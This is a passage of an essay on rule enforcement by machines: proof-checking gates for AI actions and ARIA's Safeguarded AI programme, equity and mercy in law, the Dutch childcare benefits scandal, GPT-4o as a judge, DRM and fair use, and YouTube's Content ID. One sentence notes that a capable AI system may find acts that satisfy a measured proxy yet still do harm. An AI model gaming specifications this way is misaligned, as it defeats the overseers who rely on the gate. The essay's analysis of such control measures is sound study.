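One version of the puzzle uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could test the even numbers in turn and open the safe at the first exception. Nobody knows whether the program would ever open it. Pérez-Acle's tests of up to a million steps all permitted the program.

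He also shows how to build, for any sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound rulebook never provides one, and the program searches forever without doing harm. Its code is about as long as the rulebook. Kang and Kim reach a related conclusion about AI that suggests candidate proofs or attacks. A better AI will find more of the answers that exist within a given time, but it cannot turn the search into a method that settles every case.

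If the programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running each one in a sealed environment for the full period. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

The theorem is about the worst case, and Pérez-Acle says it gives no rate of harm and does not show that deployed systems fail. He separately tested his methods on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. The methods certified 98.2% as never performing the forbidden operation, with no errors. A confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same thing whatever a secret is, was much harder to check. The methods certified 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish. These programs are tiny, so the figures do not predict how a gate would treat a hospital's AI.

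Refusing a program that opens the safe only if a rulebook approves it would be no great loss. The theorem shows that some refusals of safe programs are unavoidable, but it gives little reason to think that those programs are useful. Turing's result is not the source of the corridor robot's problem, because the robot's plans are short and its calculations always finish. For most practical gates, cautious models and the difficulty of finding proofs will probably cause more refusals of safe acts than the limit the theorem describes.

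### What a gate can guarantee

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations without classifying every program, if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The gatekeeper can hold back safe programs that are not on the list. Some gatekeepers already work this way. The eBPF verifier, which guards the kernel of the Linux operating system, admits only extensions that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

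Someone still has to decide which acts the gate must admit. For a hospital, these might include sending a patient's records to any clinic about to treat the patient in an emergency. Mathematics can show whether a checkable list covers those acts only after someone has chosen them. If nobody chooses them, the gate admits whatever happens to be easy to prove.

### Ten thousand acts

In an invented example, an AI system proposes 10,000 acts, of which 100 are harmful. The gate refuses all 100. It can prove that 9,108 of the 9,900 safe acts (92%) are safe, so it admits those and refuses the other 792. About 89% of the 892 acts it refuses are therefore safe.

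If *h* is the share of proposed acts that are harmful and *c* is the share of safe acts that the gate can prove, the safe share of all refusals is

$$\frac{(1-h)(1-c)}{(1-h)(1-c)+h}$$

Better proofs reduce the share of refusals that are mistaken. If the gate could prove 99% of the safe acts safe, it would refuse only 99 of them, about half of all refusals. But when an AI system is better behaved, a refusal is weaker evidence that an act is harmful. If only 10 of the 10,000 acts were harmful and the gate still proved 92% of the rest safe, almost 99% of refusals would be mistaken.

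The gate has done what its designers promised, since no harmful act got through. Whether it is reasonable to refuse 792 safe acts as well depends on what they are. If they are plans for a robot that can try again more slowly, hardly anyone will notice. If they are transfers of medical records, many patients will wait for treatment, and they will need someone with the power to review the refusal. That person cannot tell the safe acts from the 100 harmful ones from the gate's output, because all 892 lack a proof. Staff who learn that about nine in ten refusals are mistaken may also start to override them all, which would let the harmful acts through.

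People with unusual needs would probably face more refusals than others, because a model tends to be most conservative about situations its designers knew least about.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be valid even if the specification is wrong. The hospital's formula for an authorised system went out of date, but a specification can also leave something out from the start. Suppose a resuscitation team comes running down the corridor and the robot stops in their way. The robot still meets its specification, because nobody wrote a rule about keeping out of the way.

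The early work on proof-carrying code had a similar gap. According to Appel and Felten (2001), the first system enforced a policy about which parts of memory a program could read, write or execute. A program could satisfy that policy and still calculate everyone's wages wrongly. Appel and Felten showed how to write much broader policies and how to reason about whether the host computer meets its own obligations under them. They also showed how to check that these policies are consistent, but a consistent policy can still be a bad one.

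Broader rules are harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague at the edges, and cases can also arise that no drafter foresaw, a problem known as open texture. Designers can replace harm with something measurable that usually accompanies it, but a capable AI system may find acts that stay within the measured limit and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need formal specifications, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. This seems right, though people would still have to decide which candidate was better in those cases.

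### Where ARIA's programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

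The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18m to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, events proved this wrong. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

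Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis for the programme in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and emphasises making society more resilient instead. Most of the work now concerns proofs about specific software and hardware, a much narrower task than approving everything a powerful AI system does.

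Ammann also expects that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a democratic advantage, because outsiders can read and dispute a written specification. That would help a campaigner who objects to the rule as a whole more than a patient whose records the gate has just blocked. Ammann lists contestability among the programme's open problems and asks which institutions could sustain it, along with accountability and legitimacy, once the technology is in use.

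## Equity: correcting a rule that catches the wrong case

When the hospital's gate blocks a patient's records because the emergency clinic is not on the approved list, the rule clearly covers the transfer but gives the wrong result. Because the rule's application is clear, this is not a case of open texture. Legal theorists call such a rule over-inclusive, because its wording forbids some acts that its purpose gives no reason to forbid. Equity is the correction of the rule in such a case.

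The older, philosophical sense of "equity" is the one that matters for machine enforcement, but English lawyers also use the word for a branch of law that grew out of the Lord Chancellor's power to relieve hardship. Over the centuries that power became a set of ordinary legal rules, so equity in the courts can now be as strict as any other law.

### Aristotle on good rules that go wrong

In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that equity corrects legal justice where the law's generality makes it go wrong. This explains how an equitable person can be just while sometimes departing from the law, even though following the law is also supposed to be just. Laws have to be general, but many general statements about human affairs are true only for the most part. A sensible lawmaker knows this and legislates for the usual case anyway. Aristotle therefore attributes the error to the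 subject matter rather than to the law or the lawmaker.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* adds a practical reason for writing laws broadly. A law about wounding cannot list every kind and size of weapon, because a lifetime would be too short to finish the list. *Aristotle's Theory of Equity* (Shiner, 1994) cites an example from the *Rhetoric* in which someone who brushes against another person while wearing a finger-ring is technically guilty of assault under such a law.

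Aristotle tells the judge in such a case to say what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present, and would have put into the law if he had known. The judge must therefore follow the lawmaker's purpose. He can acquit the wearer of the ring because no lawmaker worried about weapons would have wanted a conviction, but not because he himself thinks the penalty for assault is too high. Aristotle compares the result to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

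The method works less well when the lawmaker had no settled view to recover. Hart thought this was common, and he was probably right about the toy car in the park. The clinic is an easier case because the hospital's managers made their list to keep records away from strangers, and they would have added a clinic that was about to operate on one of their patients.

Shiner argues that equity does not fill gaps in the law. If it did, a more detailed legal system would need it less, and a mature one would hardly need it. But every new provision is another general statement that can apply to the wrong case. The same is true of a safety specification. Engineers can and should add an exception for emergency clinics, but they are then doing the lawmaker's job again, and the exception will cover some wrong cases too, such as a fraudster who registers as an emergency clinic.

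### Mercy is leniency towards someone the rule rightly catches

Equity and mercy can both lead an official to let someone off, but for different reasons. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, explains that equity reduces a penalty the person did not deserve, while mercy reduces a deserved one out of compassion for the wrongdoer. A driver caught doing 35 mph past a 25 mph sign that the road crew forgot to remove has a claim in equity. If a driver has no excuse but his wife has just died, an officer who lets him off out of compassion is showing mercy.

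Legal practice has often confused equity with mercy. For centuries the English law of murder did not distinguish deliberate from accidental killing, and the Crown used its prerogative of mercy to spare people who had killed by accident. This was really equity, because they did not deserve a murderer's punishment. The 1949 case of Duffy is closer to true mercy. A woman in an abusive and violent marriage killed her husband after a quarrel, when he had gone to bed. The courts rejected her plea of provocation because she had not suddenly lost self-control. The jury had recommended mercy, the authorities commuted her death sentence to life imprisonment, and she was free in less than three years. Tasioulas accepts for the sake of argument that the courts applied the law of provocation correctly, but still sees good reason to have punished her less.

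Nussbaum (1993) argues in *Equity and Mercy* that life puts so many obstacles in the way of obeying the law that anyone who looks closely at a case will find mitigating facts far more often than aggravating ones. Close attention therefore tends to make judges lenient. Tasioulas replies that this tendency does not explain why it would be wrong for a judge to add to the legal penalty. His explanation is that people have a right to know beforehand what punishment they risk, and an unexpectedly light sentence does not violate that right.

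Tasioulas defends mercy in court against some philosophers who think that if justice requires ten years, giving seven is unjust. He argues that desert is only one of the things that bear on punishment. He imagines a father who breaks a law requiring smoke detectors and then loses his whole family in a fire they would probably have survived with a detector. His loss doesn't reduce his guilt, but it would be cruel to impose the full penalty on top of that loss.

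The distinction between equity and mercy affects what a machine takes away. A speed limiter prevents the offence, so there is no penalty for mercy to reduce. Equity may still be needed if the limiter holds a car to a limit that makes no sense on that road. An automatic fine can remove both. Better drafting can reduce the need for equity, but it cannot replace mercy, because mercy applies where the rule is sound.

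Ordinary law provides only a limited amount of either. Lucy (2022), in *The Death of Law*, points out that an English driver who causes a crash cannot escape liability for negligence by showing that he was in the middle of a divorce, had flu and had slept badly. Modern law deliberately ignores most of a person's circumstances and allows a short list of excuses, so a machine that ignores those circumstances is often doing what the courts already do.

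### Schauer's case for applying the rule anyway

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, defends officials who apply a rule even where it misfires. He treats rules as generalisations. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a generalisation about age and responsibility. It is over-inclusive, since it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive, since it lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds on. An official can treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and set it aside whenever its purpose points the other way. Or the official can take the limit as a reason to refuse the careful fifteen-year-old as well. For Schauer, only the second official is really following a rule. (He also allows for a position in between, in which the official makes the best decision each time but counts the value of having a rule as one of the considerations.)

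He illustrates how much this matters with a police officer. If she is told to ticket all drivers who exceed 55 mph, and nobody else, she has to find out how fast each car was going, but she has no power to decide who deserves to be let off. If she is told to "ensure safe driving", she can ignore a driver doing 60 on an empty road, but she can also stop one doing 50 because she dislikes the look of him.

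The usual argument for the first instruction is predictability, since drivers who know the number can plan around it. Schauer thinks people often overstate this argument, and notes that decisions can be predictable without rules if the people making them share the same outlook. He puts more weight on how a rule takes power from the person who applies it and leaves it with the person who made it. Radin (1991) says she is sympathetic to him on this point, though her reply, *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases*, is mostly devoted to her doubts about his work. The restraint is worth having where there is reason to distrust a particular group of decision-makers. They may be corrupt, badly informed or in a hurry, and an official who wrongly believes a case is exceptional usually feels as sure as one who is right.

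Schauer has some sympathy with the view that officials should reject strict rules more often than they do. He describes American law as a system in which rules have presumptive force, so a judge follows a rule unless there is a strong enough reason not to. Yet human courts can apply a rule as literally as any computer. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), one of his examples, a statute required holders of mining claims to file their papers each year "prior to December 31". The Locke family filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they had lost their claims, although Congress almost certainly meant the end of the year.

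Schauer observes that a decision-maker could resolve to follow a rule blindly for the next 10,000 cases without revisiting that choice. A machine does roughly this, except that a person can still break the resolution at case 4,000 on seeing something appalling. His argument about power also changes when a machine applies the rule. A strict rule is supposed to leave power with the legislature, but programmers take some of it when they decide what counts as one offence or how far over the limit triggers a ticket. The defence of strict rules therefore applies to machines only to the extent that the coded rule matches the one the lawmaker made.

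Schauer says that a restaurant seems to assert less authority when it admits a well-behaved guide dog despite its "No dogs allowed" sign than when it stretches the sign to cover bears and pigs. Courts have generally taken the same view of criminal law, narrowing rules more readily than they widen them. A language model used as a second check on a proof gate can only add refusals, so it can extend a prohibition but can't make an exception to one.

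### A rough test for strictness

A simple model, invented for illustration and not taken from Schauer, shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in a share *p* of the cases it covers. An official with discretion rightly grants an exception in a proportion *t* of those cases and wrongly grants one in a proportion *f* of the rest. Each wrong refusal does harm *L*, and each wrong exception does harm *H*.

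Strict enforcement refuses every exception, so its average cost per case is *pL*. Discretion costs *p*(1−*t*)*L* for the misfires that the official misses, plus (1−*p*)*fH* for the wrong exceptions. Strict enforcement does better when

$$(1-p)fH > ptL$$

Suppose a rule misfires in 2% of cases, and a fairly good official spots 80% of the misfires but wrongly excuses 5% of everyone else. Each wrong refusal does 10 units of harm, and each wrong exception does *H* units. In 10,000 cases, the rule misfires 200 times. The official corrects 160 of these, which prevents 1,600 units of harm, but also wrongly excuses 490 people, about three for every person rightly excused, because ordinary cases are so much more common. Strict enforcement does less harm overall if *H* is more than about 3.3.

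So strict enforcement is better once a wrong exception is about a third as bad as a wrong refusal. If the official wrongly excuses 1% instead of 5%, the threshold rises to about 16. Discretion is easily justified when an official lets a driver off with a warning for doing 28 in a 25 mph zone, because *H* is tiny. For the launch of a nuclear weapon, *H* is so large that hardly any official could be accurate enough to justify discretion.

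The model leaves out several things, some of which favour strictness and some discretion. Officials cost money, and when people learn that exceptions are available, some will invent stories to get them, which raises *f*. Both of these favour strictness, as does the value people place on knowing where they stand. On the other side, an average hides how losses are spread. Ten thousand people might each lose a little from lax enforcement, while strictness ruins 200. In an emergency, *L* may be a life. The model also holds *p* fixed, but in practice repeated exceptions show the lawmaker where the rule is wrong, and a lawmaker who never allows any may not find out. Finally, the model assumes that everyone agrees which cases are misfires, and that *t* and *f* are the same for everybody, though officials may be biased in whom they excuse.

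### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority demanded repayment of childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had made small mistakes or none. The state paid most of a family's childcare costs in advance and the parents paid the rest. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority decided they were entitled to nothing for that year and reclaimed the entire benefit.

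Suppose, for illustration, that childcare costs €11,000 and the state pays €10,000 of it. The parents can document only €900 of their €1,000 share, so they have proof for about 99% of the costs. Under a proportionate rule, they would return about 1% of the benefit, or around €91. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay all €10,000. Real families faced such claims for several years at once, and many owed tens of thousands of euros.

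A committee of the Dutch parliament concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. About 70,000 have since applied for redress, and the authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims.

The rule was meant to stop people claiming for childcare they had not paid for, and taking €10,000 from a family over a missing €100 did little to serve that purpose. Aristotle's judge would easily have corrected the result. For years, however, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the statute left no room to consider proportionality. In October 2019 it reinterpreted the statute, without waiting for parliament to amend it. It ruled that parents who had paid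 part of the costs could keep a corresponding part of the benefit, and that the tax authority had to weigh the consequences for the family before deciding how much to reclaim. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

Software played a part. From 2013 the tax authority selected applications for checking with a self-learning risk model that used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how this exposed non-Dutch parents to more checks by officials who did not know why the model had selected a file. But in one notorious early case, fraud investigators targeted the customers of a single childminding agency, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment of 232 families.

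Most of the severity seems to have come from people, through the way officials and judges read the statute. The model influenced which families the authority examined, and discriminatory selection is a serious wrong in itself. But if the authority had chosen families at random, those selected would still have faced ruin. Under a proportionate reading of the statute, even a badly biased selection would have left most innocent parents with some paperwork and a small bill.

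The affair therefore suggests that keeping people in charge does not guarantee equity. People at every stage had some power to object, and in the model above, *t* was close to zero for a decade. In 2017 a senior lawyer at the tax authority wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Zittrain is right that somebody in a long chain of enforcement may object, but the objection helps only if someone with authority acts on it.

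Still, the correction came from a court that could read the same words differently. If the all-or-nothing reading had been coded into a fully automatic recovery system, the ruling would have had no effect until someone changed the code. In 2020, Parliament added hardship provisions to the benefits law so that officials can depart from a rule where it would cause serious unfairness. Drafters who include such a clause write equity into the statute. They admit that the rule will misfire and give someone the power to correct the result, but the clause does not force that person to use it.

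### Language models as judges

If officials can be this rigid, a machine might decide cases no worse, and possibly better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a large language model OpenAI released in 2024, a simulated appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal came from an international war crimes prosecution and had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

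Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved in much the same way, while professional judges responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they concluded that it was a formalist, meaning a judge who sticks to the legal rule. The difference may be smaller than it sounds. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture by Posner, the defendant's attributes influenced the human judges only "at the margins".

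The experiment did not test whether a machine can do equity. A defendant's likeability may be a reason for mercy, or it may be an irrelevant fact that rules exist to exclude, but it does not show that a rule has misfired. A judge who responds to sympathy will probably grant more exceptions of both kinds, raising both *t* and *f*. GPT-4o's insensitivity to sympathy should keep *f* down, but its *t* is unknown. Measuring it would take a different experiment, in which the rule plainly covers a case outside its purpose, such as the guide dog in the restaurant. GPT-4o is also an old model, and developers could train a newer one to give more weight to a rule's purpose.

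GPT-4o's close adherence to precedent is more worrying. By 2019 the Council of State had ruled in favour of all-or-nothing recovery for years, and it had to depart from those decisions to help the parents. A judge that followed precedent as closely as GPT-4o did would probably have ruled against them.

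## Copy protection and the loss of fair use

Like the hardship clause that the Dutch parliament added, which works only if an official can apply it, fair use in American copyright law depends on human judgment. This broad exception lets people copy from a protected work without permission for purposes such as teaching and criticism, and courts decide case by case what is fair. But since the 1990s publishers have sold many films, songs and books with software locks that have no way to determine whether the copying they prevent would have been fair.

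### Keys, players and permitted devices

These locks are generally called digital rights management, or DRM. The publisher encrypts the work, so that the file is useless without a key, and gives keys only to devices or programs that follow its conditions. DVDs use a system called CSS. In the trial judge's account, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Code As Speech*, licensed players can decrypt and play a film but cannot copy it. Manufacturers accept that limit to get the keys, and people who buy the players have no say in it.

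Other systems attach different conditions. Zittrain describes Apple's FairPlay, which let a purchased song exist on five registered devices at once, and Microsoft's Zune player, on which a song received from another owner expired after three plays or three days. A streaming service typically checks the subscription and the device before it sends a key, and it can refuse a later request. A computer can test all these conditions by checking things such as a key, a count or a date.

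### A three-minute film clip

Fair use depends on four factors, which the Copyright Act tells courts to weigh together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the person used, and how important that part is
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Suppose a teacher wants to copy three minutes of a two-hour film from a DVD so that her class can compare the scene with the novel it came from. She would probably win a fair use case, because her purpose is educational and she is copying only 2.5% of the film. Hardly anyone will decide against buying the film after seeing three minutes in class, although the studio might reply that it sells licences for clips. The film is fiction, which counts slightly against her, because courts protect creative works more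 strongly than factual ones.

The DVD player tests none of this. It blocks her copy exactly as it would block a pirate's copy of the whole disc.

The amount copied is a poor guide to fair use by itself. Engineers could build a more generous lock that let anyone copy, say, 3% of a work, but it would still get some cases wrong. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that people could record entire television programmes at home to watch later, which a 3% limit would have prevented. A year later, in *Harper & Row v. Nation*, it held that a magazine had infringed copyright by printing about 300 words from former President Ford's unpublished memoirs, a manuscript of some 200,000 words. A 3% limit would have allowed this, even though the magazine had taken the part that readers most wanted.

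### A separate ban on breaking the lock

A teacher with the right software could break the encryption, but Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) makes that illegal. It bans both circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying other people with tools to do so. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the ban can apply even when the final use would not infringe copyright. Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence to infringement, but circumvention is a separate violation, so the teacher could break the law even if all four fair use factors were in the teacher's favour.

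The leading early case, *Universal v. Corley* (2001), concerned DeCSS, a program that hackers wrote in 1999 to decrypt DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put it on his website, and eight film studios sued. According to the Second Circuit, the defendants obeyed a preliminary order to take the program down but kept linking to other sites that carried it, which they called "electronic civil disobedience". The court upheld an injunction against both posting the program and knowingly linking to sites that carried it.

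The court rejected the fair use argument. The defendants did not claim to be making fair use of any film themselves, and the judges saw no constitutional guarantee that fair users could copy by their preferred method or in the original format. A critic could still quote the dialogue or film the screen. A teacher therefore has a right only to a worse copy, which may be enough for a lesson about plot but is of little use for one about lighting.

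### Exemptions every three years

Congress foresaw some of this trouble, so every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, can lift the ban on circumvention for particular classes of work where it is hindering lawful uses or is likely to. The first exemption for film clips, in 2006, covered only professors of film and media studies. The current list, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, also covers excerpts used by other college teachers and by schoolteachers.

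People with time to deliberate make these decisions. The Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* records about 50 submissions on the proposed classes and three days of public hearings. The Office recommended over two dozen exemptions and the Librarian adopted them all, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). One notable refusal was for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office thought the obstacles facing those researchers lay outside section 1201.

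For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office has reviewed 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). That exemption drew serious opposition and must go through the full process again. The Office has sorted it and the new proposals into ten classes and will take comments until March 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

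These exemptions protect fair use only weakly. They cover classes of use, so someone whose fair use falls outside every class has to wait up to three years and then argue for a new one. They also lift only the ban on breaking a lock, not the ban on supplying tools to do so. Nobody may sell a teacher a program made for decrypting her DVD, even when an exemption allows her to decrypt it.

In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge to section 1201. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had sued in 2016 on behalf of an inventor and a computer science professor, Matthew Green. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), they argued that the section stifles fair use, which they regarded as protected speech. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment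 Challenge to the DMCA*, the court held that the section regulates conduct, not speech, and that the Librarian's power to grant exemptions is constitutional. Because the suit attacked the statute as a whole, the ruling does not show that every application of it to fair users would be lawful.

### Burk and Cohen's keys in escrow

Two American law professors, Dan Burk and Julie Cohen, had proposed a different remedy in *Fair Use Infrastructure for Rights Management Systems* (2001). Publishers would first design their locks to allow some ordinary copying, such as the few pages or seconds that people customarily copy for themselves. For anything beyond that, a trusted third party, possibly a public body such as the Library of Congress, would hold the keys in escrow and release them to people who applied to make fair use of a work. A publisher that refused to deposit its keys would lose the law's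 protection against circumvention.

The first level has the same weakness as the 3% limit. Burk and Cohen did not believe that programmers could reduce fair use to an algorithm, so they proposed the second level. A person at the escrow office can understand that an applicant is teaching a class or writing a hostile review, which a DVD player cannot detect. Even if the office gave out keys fairly freely, people would still decide what was fair, because a court could hear about the actual use afterwards and rule on it, as it can with photocopying.

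The plan has drawbacks. Fair use normally requires nobody's permission, and a critic might not want a record that he requested the key to a film he means to attack, so Burk and Cohen wanted the escrow office to protect applicants' privacy. Keys could also leak. Congress never adopted the plan, so nobody knows how well it would have worked, but it would have given the teacher a lawful option that required no hacking skills.

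### Content ID and its dispute figures

Automated enforcement now also applies to copies that people have already made and want to publish. YouTube's Content ID system compares every upload with reference files that rights holders supply. If it finds a match, it automatically blocks the video, collects its advertising revenue for the rights holder or only tracks its audience, depending on what the rights holder chose beforehand.

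TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* cites YouTube's transparency report, which counts 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, up 14% from 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes.

A dispute rate that low shows that uploaders accept nearly all claims. Many of those claims are surely correct, since people upload a great deal of music they have no right to. But an uncontested claim may still be wrong, so the dispute rate does not establish that the system is about 99.5% accurate. Uploaders won disputes over about 8.7 million claims. If only 1% of the undisputed claims were also mistaken, another 25 million errors would have gone uncorrected. We cannot tell from the report whether the true share is 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

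Uploaders have reasons to accept a bad claim. A dispute goes first to the claimant, who has up to 30 days to respond, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. An uploader who loses can appeal, but the claimant may then file a formal removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike. EFF argues in a white paper on Content ID that creators depend so heavily on YouTube that many give up the revenue or edit out lawful material rather than risk their accounts. The figures do not include people who never upload a clip because they expect a claim.

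Uploaders also seem more likely to contest a claim when more is at stake. When rights holders used YouTube's web form, which asks for a video's removal, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals. That is about nineteen times the rate for Content ID claims, over 90% of which only redirect the advertising money. Part of the gap must come from worse claims, though, because YouTube judged more than 6% of the web form requests to be probable false assertions of ownership.

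The 67% rate should not be applied to the other 2.49 billion claims, because people probably dispute the claims they are surest are wrong. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, an uploader "wins" if the claimant releases the claim or lets 30 days pass without replying, so an uploader may win without anyone considering whether the use was fair. Losses are no better evidence, because at that stage the claimant is judging its own claim. In 2025, only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant had to sue or give up. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so courts heard about a hundred at most.

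Testing the system directly avoids some of these problems. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, uploaded several thousand videos in private mode to see which ones Content ID would claim. They call the technology advanced and focus on the institutional arrangements around it. Better matching would not settle fair use, because a video that mocks a song may be lawful even when Content ID correctly recognises the song.

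### The European court's answer

In April 2022, the European Union's highest court ruled on this problem in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19). Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' infringing uploads unless the platforms make best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland argued that platforms could do this only by filtering all uploads in advance, and that this violated freedom of expression.

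The court agreed that large platforms would in practice have to filter uploads and that filtering limits free expression. It still upheld Article 17 because the directive has safeguards. Platforms must not end up blocking lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody. Users must have a complaints procedure, with human review of decisions to block. The court added that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also cannot be required to block uploads if they would need an independent legal assessment to establish that the uploads are unlawful.

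This is a stricter standard than *Corley*, because it puts the duty on whoever runs the machine. A right to complain later does not excuse a filter that blocks too much at the start. It is doubtful that any filter meets this standard. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) reports that automatic filters still cannot meaningfully take copyright exceptions into account. A platform could comply by blocking only near-complete copies and letting doubtful cases through for a person to review, but it would miss some infringement.

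### The rights holders' case

Rights holders reply that people cannot judge every copy. Google Search alone received more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, though many concerned pages that Google had never indexed. Unauthorised films still get past Content ID. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes a set of uploads with over 250 million views in total, including a Disney film that more than 200,000 people watched on YouTube around the time of its release.

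They also say that locks made new services possible. Free State Foundation's *Court Rejects Overstated First Amendment Challenge to Anti-Circumvention Rights* (2024) argues that owners of valuable media must be able to control who has access. A studio can rent a film for a few dollars because the rental expires, and a subscription would be hard to sell if customers could keep everything after paying for one month. Content ID has a similar defence. By the end of 2024 it had paid rights holders over $12 billion, and many of the videos that earned the money would otherwise have come down. The argument for locks is good for rentals and subscriptions but weaker for works that people buy outright. In 2009 Apple stopped putting locks on the songs it sold, and the market for them survived.

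Their last argument is that software locks are easy to break. Once one skilled person writes a program like DeCSS, anyone can run it. Rights holders conclude that the law must ban breaking the locks, and that a broad exception for fair users would make the tools available to everyone. That risk is real, but pirates already have the tools. The ban probably has the most effect on people like the teacher, who would rather give up the clip than break the law.

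### Permission to break a lock

In the United States, lawmakers responded to the lock mainly by letting some people break it. This helps those people only to the extent that the lock can be broken. Teachers can use their exemption because hackers broke CSS in 1999 and programs descended from DeCSS are still easy to find, even though supplying them is illegal. If CSS had been unbreakable, the exemption would have been useless to teachers, however well the Copyright Office had drafted it.

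Designers of proof gates hope to build locks that nobody can break. A statute could allow hospitals to send records to an emergency clinic in all cases, but it would not help a patient if the specification for the hospital's gate left out that exception. An exception to a rule enforced by a gate has to bind the people who build and run the gate, as Burk and Cohen's escrow would have done and as the European court's ruling does. Those people would have to write the exception into the specification or give someone a key.

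## Human discretion: leniency, bias and the case for automation

Officials who can make exceptions to a rule can grant them to some people and refuse others who have just as good a claim. The case for automated enforcement depends heavily on evidence that officials use this power unevenly. Much of the best evidence comes from traffic policing, because the offence is simple, officers write huge numbers of tickets, and cameras now enforce some of the same speed limits.

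### Choices between the breach and the penalty

Several people's choices affect whether a speeding driver is punished and how severely. Police commanders decide which roads to watch, and an officer picks one speeding car out of several. The officer can then give a warning, or write a ticket for a lower speed than the radar showed. Later, a prosecutor can drop the charge, or a judge can impose a lighter sentence.

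Most of these choices leave little trace. Court records list the tickets but not the cars that officers ignored, so a driver with a ticket cannot find out how many others did the same thing and were not stopped.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, examined hidden choices of this kind in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He counted a decision to do nothing as an exercise of discretion, so the officer's choice to let a car pass counts too. Davis wanted to abolish discretion that served no purpose, but he thought any legal system needs a good deal of discretion because rule-makers cannot foresee every case and some people deserve individual treatment. He proposed to confine the rest with clearer rules, to structure it by making officials publish their policies and give reasons, and to check it by having others review their decisions.

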